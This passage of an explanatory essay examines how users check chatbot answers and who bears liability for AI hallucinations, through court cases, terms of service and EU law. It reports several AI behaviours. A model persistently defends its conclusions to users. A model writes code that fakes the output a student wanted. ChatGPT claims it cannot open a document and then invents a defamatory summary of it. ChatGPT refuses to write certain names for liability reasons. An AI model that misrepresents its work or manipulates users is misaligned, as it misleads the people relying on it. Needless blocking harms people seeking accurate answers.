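Walsh counts 72 consultants, all of whom tried to validate the output, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244. If the 72 are part of the 244, about 30% of the consultants challenged the model during the task. The log wouldn't show whether the others checked elsewhere.

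Stephen Downes, a writer on learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. This is a strong objection to the idea that the model was defending errors, because a human analyst might also stand by a reasonable recommendation. Walsh also doesn't say how many consultants gave in. But if a model defends its conclusion whatever the evidence, its defense doesn't help the reader decide whether to believe it, and that is reason enough to check elsewhere.

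Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested the model's verdicts directly by asking ChatGPT to judge 719 hypotheses from business research. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, using GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, using GPT-5 mini. Since guessing would get half of them right, the later model was 60% of the way from chance to perfect:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The answers were also inconsistent. Judging a research hypothesis is harder than confirming a birthplace, and GPT-5 mini is a small model, so a leading model asked about ordinary facts should do better.

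Having a model check its own claims can be useful even if it is right only 80% of the time, as long as the check takes a few seconds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the model judges 80% of both true and false claims correctly. It approves 760 true claims and 10 false ones, so 1.3% of the approved claims are wrong, down from 5%. Of the 230 it rejects, 40 are false. But these figures hold only if the model's second verdict is independent of its first. A model that has learned a false date will probably approve it, and asking in the same chat makes approval more likely because its earlier answer influences the verdict.

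Checking with a separate search or a different model avoids some of this. The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and suggests that companies run separate "judge agents", models whose only task is to criticise another model's output. Twelve of the 36 graduate students already compared answers from several models, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

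### Who does most of the checking

Checking takes novices longer and works less well for them. Illingworth could dismiss the 27% figure at once, but a stranger would have had to find and read his paper. If an expert needs 30 seconds to check a claim and a novice needs ten minutes, *C* is twenty times higher for the novice. Under the rule, the novice should then check fewer claims, despite being less able to spot an error by reading. Much of the burden on novices may therefore be errors they accept, which no measure of checking time would include.

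People who rely on a model can also lose the skills they need to check its work. One student in the study by Viana and colleagues had handed over so much statistical programming that they forgot how to set up a basic data table. They spent two hours prompting ChatGPT for an operation they didn't understand, then learned it in thirty minutes from documentation and videos. Soon afterwards they noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The model had written a function that generated the output they hoped to see, and they had accepted it without realizing.

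People working in a second language face a different version of the problem. The table shows how many students in each group mentioned each of four ways of coping.

| Strategy | Second-language speakers (of 15) | Native English speakers (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording prompts repeatedly | 15 | 17 |
| Checking outside the model | 12 | 19 |
| Comparing several models | 7 | 5 |
| Dropping tasks because of the trouble | 6 | 16 |

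The groups are small, but the gap in the last row is large. Second-language speakers probably lose more by giving up the tool. Nine of the 15 defended using it to meet the standard of English expected in academic work, and one said that without a writing tutor, "I have no checkpoint". Someone who needs a model to write an English sentence may also find it hard to tell whether the sentence still means what they intended. They can't always check in their first language either. One Burmese speaker found that ChatGPT couldn't read Burmese well enough to help with scholarship in that language.

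Someone who forwards an unchecked text leaves the work of checking to the recipient. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, almost half of the respondents did not list making sure an answer was accurate before sharing it as a reason for checking, although some of them may never share answers. The recipient may not know that a model wrote the text. Fifteen of the graduate students were selective about whom they told about their use of AI, and one told friends in a bar but did not mention it in the laboratory. Viana and colleagues also mention instructors who have to deal with invented sources in students' work.

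The decision rule shows why such texts can circulate without anyone checking them. Suppose a report goes to six colleagues, one of its claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost each of them $10. Each colleague has an expected loss of 50 cents, so a $1 check isn't worthwhile for any of them individually. Their combined expected loss is $3, so a single $1 check by the sender would be worthwhile for the group. The sender may not do it if an error would cost them little, and if all six colleagues check the claim themselves, they spend $6 finding out the same thing. The sender could spare them this repetition by noting which claims they had checked and against what.

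## Who is responsible for an error nobody checked

Who bears the loss when an unchecked claim does damage depends on the contract with the AI developer, the professional duties of whoever used the answer, and the laws that apply to companies that build or run chatbots. Most of these rules currently require the person who uses the answer to check it.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user "must evaluate Output for accuracy", with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The user also agrees not to treat answers as a sole source of truth and accepts that any use is at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that answers may contain material inaccuracies even if their level of detail makes them look accurate, and users agree not to rely on any answer without independently confirming it. Taken literally, this requirement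 would mean spending hours confirming an answer with 40 claims.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee of accuracy | None | None |
| Losses excluded, where the law allows | Indirect ones, such as lost profits | All kinds, including direct ones |
| Most the company will pay | 12 months of the user's payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater |

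Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Local law can override these limits, and OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

Business customers get no more help with checking. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, they are "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google asks developers who build on its models to use discretion before relying on or publishing the output, and not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Google's general terms include the same warning about professional advice.

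*Terms of (Ab)Use (2026)*, a study of generative AI services, notes that consumer protection law still relies on clauses like these in a company's terms to set expectations about quality and liability. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. OpenAI forbids users to make hiring or lending decisions about a person based on its output. If an employer does so anyway and rejects a job applicant over an invented conviction, the applicant has no contract with OpenAI and may never learn the reason.

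### Invented citations in court

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. The plaintiff's AI-generated brief in that case cited seven cases that didn't exist, according to Chief Judge Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on its panel. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty and found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had consciously avoided finding out the truth, according to a summary of the order by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

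Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions that deal with such material. It had 712 entries when Ochsner reported, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that it was gaining five or six a day. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer and 885 involving people representing themselves. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

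These figures count decisions, including warnings, not only punishments. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. The database doesn't give an error rate, because Charlotin can't include invented citations that nobody noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling in *LNU v. Blanche* shows how an error can get past several people. A California firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments in its briefs. It banned them from using AI and told them to check their citations. Mike Singh Sethi then signed a brief for three asylum seekers without checking the citations himself. The brief cited two cases that never existed and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers didn't point out these errors.

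Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two non-existent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi told the court that they were typographical errors and asked to replace them with real cases that had similar names, but those didn't support the argument either. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. The court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the two had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

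### Why the signature decides

The judges in *LNU* thought that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, and that it generally doesn't matter whether the falsehood came from software, a junior colleague or the lawyer. They didn't punish anyone for using AI. American courts required lawyers to take responsibility for their filings long before chatbots existed. If "the software got it wrong" were a defence, judges and opponents would have to check every citation themselves, because a lawyer's signature would give them little assurance.

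In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked the text. Many commenters thought existing duties already covered this, and the court dropped the proposal. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules elsewhere that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

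A lawyer who buys a specialist AI tool, not its vendor, is still responsible for checking the output. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw, to draft a brief, and had spent six hours on the draft. The name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. The legal sources they queried all existed, but the brief contained three quotations that weren't real and claimed that an earlier court had reversed a longer sentence when that court had upheld it. The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

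Errors like these are harder to catch than invented cases, and the Ninth Circuit expects them to be more dangerous in the long run because finding them can take a close reading of the source. Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. The reply brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Its author, Heather Hersh, blamed publicly available versions of the cases. The judges looked for those versions, couldn't find them, and fined her $2,500.

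The signature rule makes it clear whom to punish, but it doesn't always protect the client. Howe's client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief were made up. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered default judgment against his client, who lost the case as a result, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

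Courts are also beginning to expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit admonished a lawyer for citing two non-existent cases and, to a lesser degree, criticised opposing counsel for missing them (Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026)). But opposing counsel may be a poor safeguard. In a Mississippi fee dispute that Steptoe describes, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers.

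### Deloitte's refund

Outside the courts, a professional's duty to check usually depends on the contract with the client. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted words a federal judge never wrote. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the errors (Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press story).

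Deloitte published a corrected version in October that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. According to CFO Dive, it refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025), and the department agreed that the substance stood. That may be true, but a client pays a consultancy partly to avoid retracing the evidence itself, and it has to retrace that evidence once an outsider finds invented sources. In November, reporters found similar problems in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government.

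### Companies that answer customers by chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. According to *Courts to Companies* (2026), by the trade publication PYMNTS, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

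The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so a careful customer could have caught the mistake. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault because Air Canada set its own fares and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against them.

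In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany reached a similar conclusion about Elon Musk's xAI, which both builds and runs the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on its own X account that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction against the company.

### Suits against developers

People who sue a developer over a false statement have had less success in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary anyway, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the story was false and didn't publish it.

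In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and his own experience of the chatbot's inventions.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge rejected the idea that releasing a model that can make mistakes is negligent in itself.
- Walters had suffered no damage, since Riehl hadn't believed the story.

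OpenAI's disclaimers helped it in court, although they probably do little to help readers find errors. But Riehl had also received a more specific warning that the chatbot couldn't read the document. The case would be different for a reader who saw only the general disclaimer, believed the answer and repeated it.

Later suits test that difference. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result, the kind of damage Walters lacked. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on the merits. He sued Google that October over other statements.

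In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim over wrong information a chatbot gave him about a university. The chatbot had promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise for its developer, that the user had to prove the developer was at fault, and that the developer's warnings and efforts to improve accuracy were adequate.

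### Whether European law reaches a false answer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors. The Austrian privacy group noyb has cited this rule in two complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, only block certain information about the person. The second, in March 2025, was for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his sons. The same answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

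In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that disclaimers about possible errors are useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. This is stricter than the Georgia court's position, and it protects people who never used the chatbot. But the regulation covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to an invented study of poetry and memory.

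The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those designed for recruitment or credit scoring, to be appropriately accurate. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and developers to document their general-purpose models. None of these duties makes an ordinary chatbot's false answer a breach in itself.

The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants don't have to prove negligence. But it compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not cover Moffatt's fare, Walters's reputation or Deloitte's refund. A wrong drug dose could cause a covered injury, but the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

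In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Under the previous product liability directive, it held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Someone injured by following a chatbot's advice might argue that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice. It is unclear how courts will treat that argument.

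### The case for leaving checking to users

Users know what they will do with an answer, and a developer usually doesn't. Riehl's conduct supports this argument, because he was a journalist about to make a serious accusation and looked into it first. The lawyers in *LNU* also knew the stakes, since their clients were seeking asylum, but knowing them didn't help, because each lawyer relied on someone else to have checked.

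The argument is weaker for people who can't check well. Self-represented litigants make up 59% of the US entries in Charlotin's database. They know better than anyone what they stand to lose, but many have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. The argument fails for Walters and Holmen, who weren't the users. Someone else decided what was worth checking, and that determined whether the false story spread.

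Defenders of the present rules also point out that no developer can verify every claim. This is true of open-ended answers. Even legal research tools that search real documents gave hallucinated answers in 17% to 33% of tests, according to a study that UNC Law Library cites. But some claims are much easier to verify. The judges in *Farris* checked quotations by looking for them in the courts' opinions, and software with access to those opinions could do the same before showing a draft to a lawyer. A duty to run this check wouldn't have caught everything wrong with Howe's brief, because it would be harder to spot that the brief had stated the opposite of an earlier case's outcome.

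A third worry is that liability would make chatbots refuse useful questions. For example, in late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Blocking a name prevents the libel, but it also prevents accurate answers about Hood and anyone who shares his name. Developers facing large damages for every error would have good reason to block more names. A duty to take reasonable steps would give them less reason, because a company could meet it without being right every time.

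### The case for moving it to developers

Developers can see signals of doubt that readers can't, but these signals still produce too many false alarms to justify liability for every claim that a detector could have flagged. The signal in *Walters* was much clearer, because the system had already reported that it couldn't open the document when it summarised it. A developer can reasonably be expected to prevent that without solving hallucination in general.

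Thousands of users also waste effort when they each repeat a check that a developer could build once. The invented case "Eduardo v. Garland" appeared in two briefs from Sethi's firm. The writers may have copied it from one brief into the other, but an automatic search for the case would have caught it in both. Other errors have no single fix. If noyb's account is right, OpenAI couldn't correct even one birthday inside its model, and a filter for that birthday wouldn't prevent errors about anyone else's.

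A developer's check may be worth its cost on some answers and not on others. In an invented example, users act on 1,000 of a million answers without checking them, and each of the 1,000 has a 5% chance of an error that costs $1,000. The expected loss is $50,000. If the developer's check costs five cents an answer and catches half of the errors, checking all million answers would cost $50,000 and save $25,000. If 20,000 of the answers contain legal citations, and these include half of the 1,000 that users act on unchecked, checking only those 20,000 would cost $1,000 and save $12,500. By this reasoning, the law should expect developers to check the kinds of claim that are cheap to verify and costly to get wrong, and leave most of the rest to readers.

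Developers also profit from answers that sound authoritative. This matters because their contracts shield them from most of the cost of errors, though the profit alone doesn't show that they can prevent errors more cheaply than users. The median dollar figure in Vaquill's count of US lawyers' cases is $3,000. A lawyer who had paid OpenAI $20 a month could recover at most 8% of that $3,000, even if a court accepted the claim.

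Judges can keep holding lawyers responsible for the filings they sign while letting them recover part of the loss from a negligent AI developer, much as a shop that sells a faulty appliance can often recover from its supplier. This would give developers more reason to check that the cases their systems cite exist, and lawyers would still have good reason to read them.
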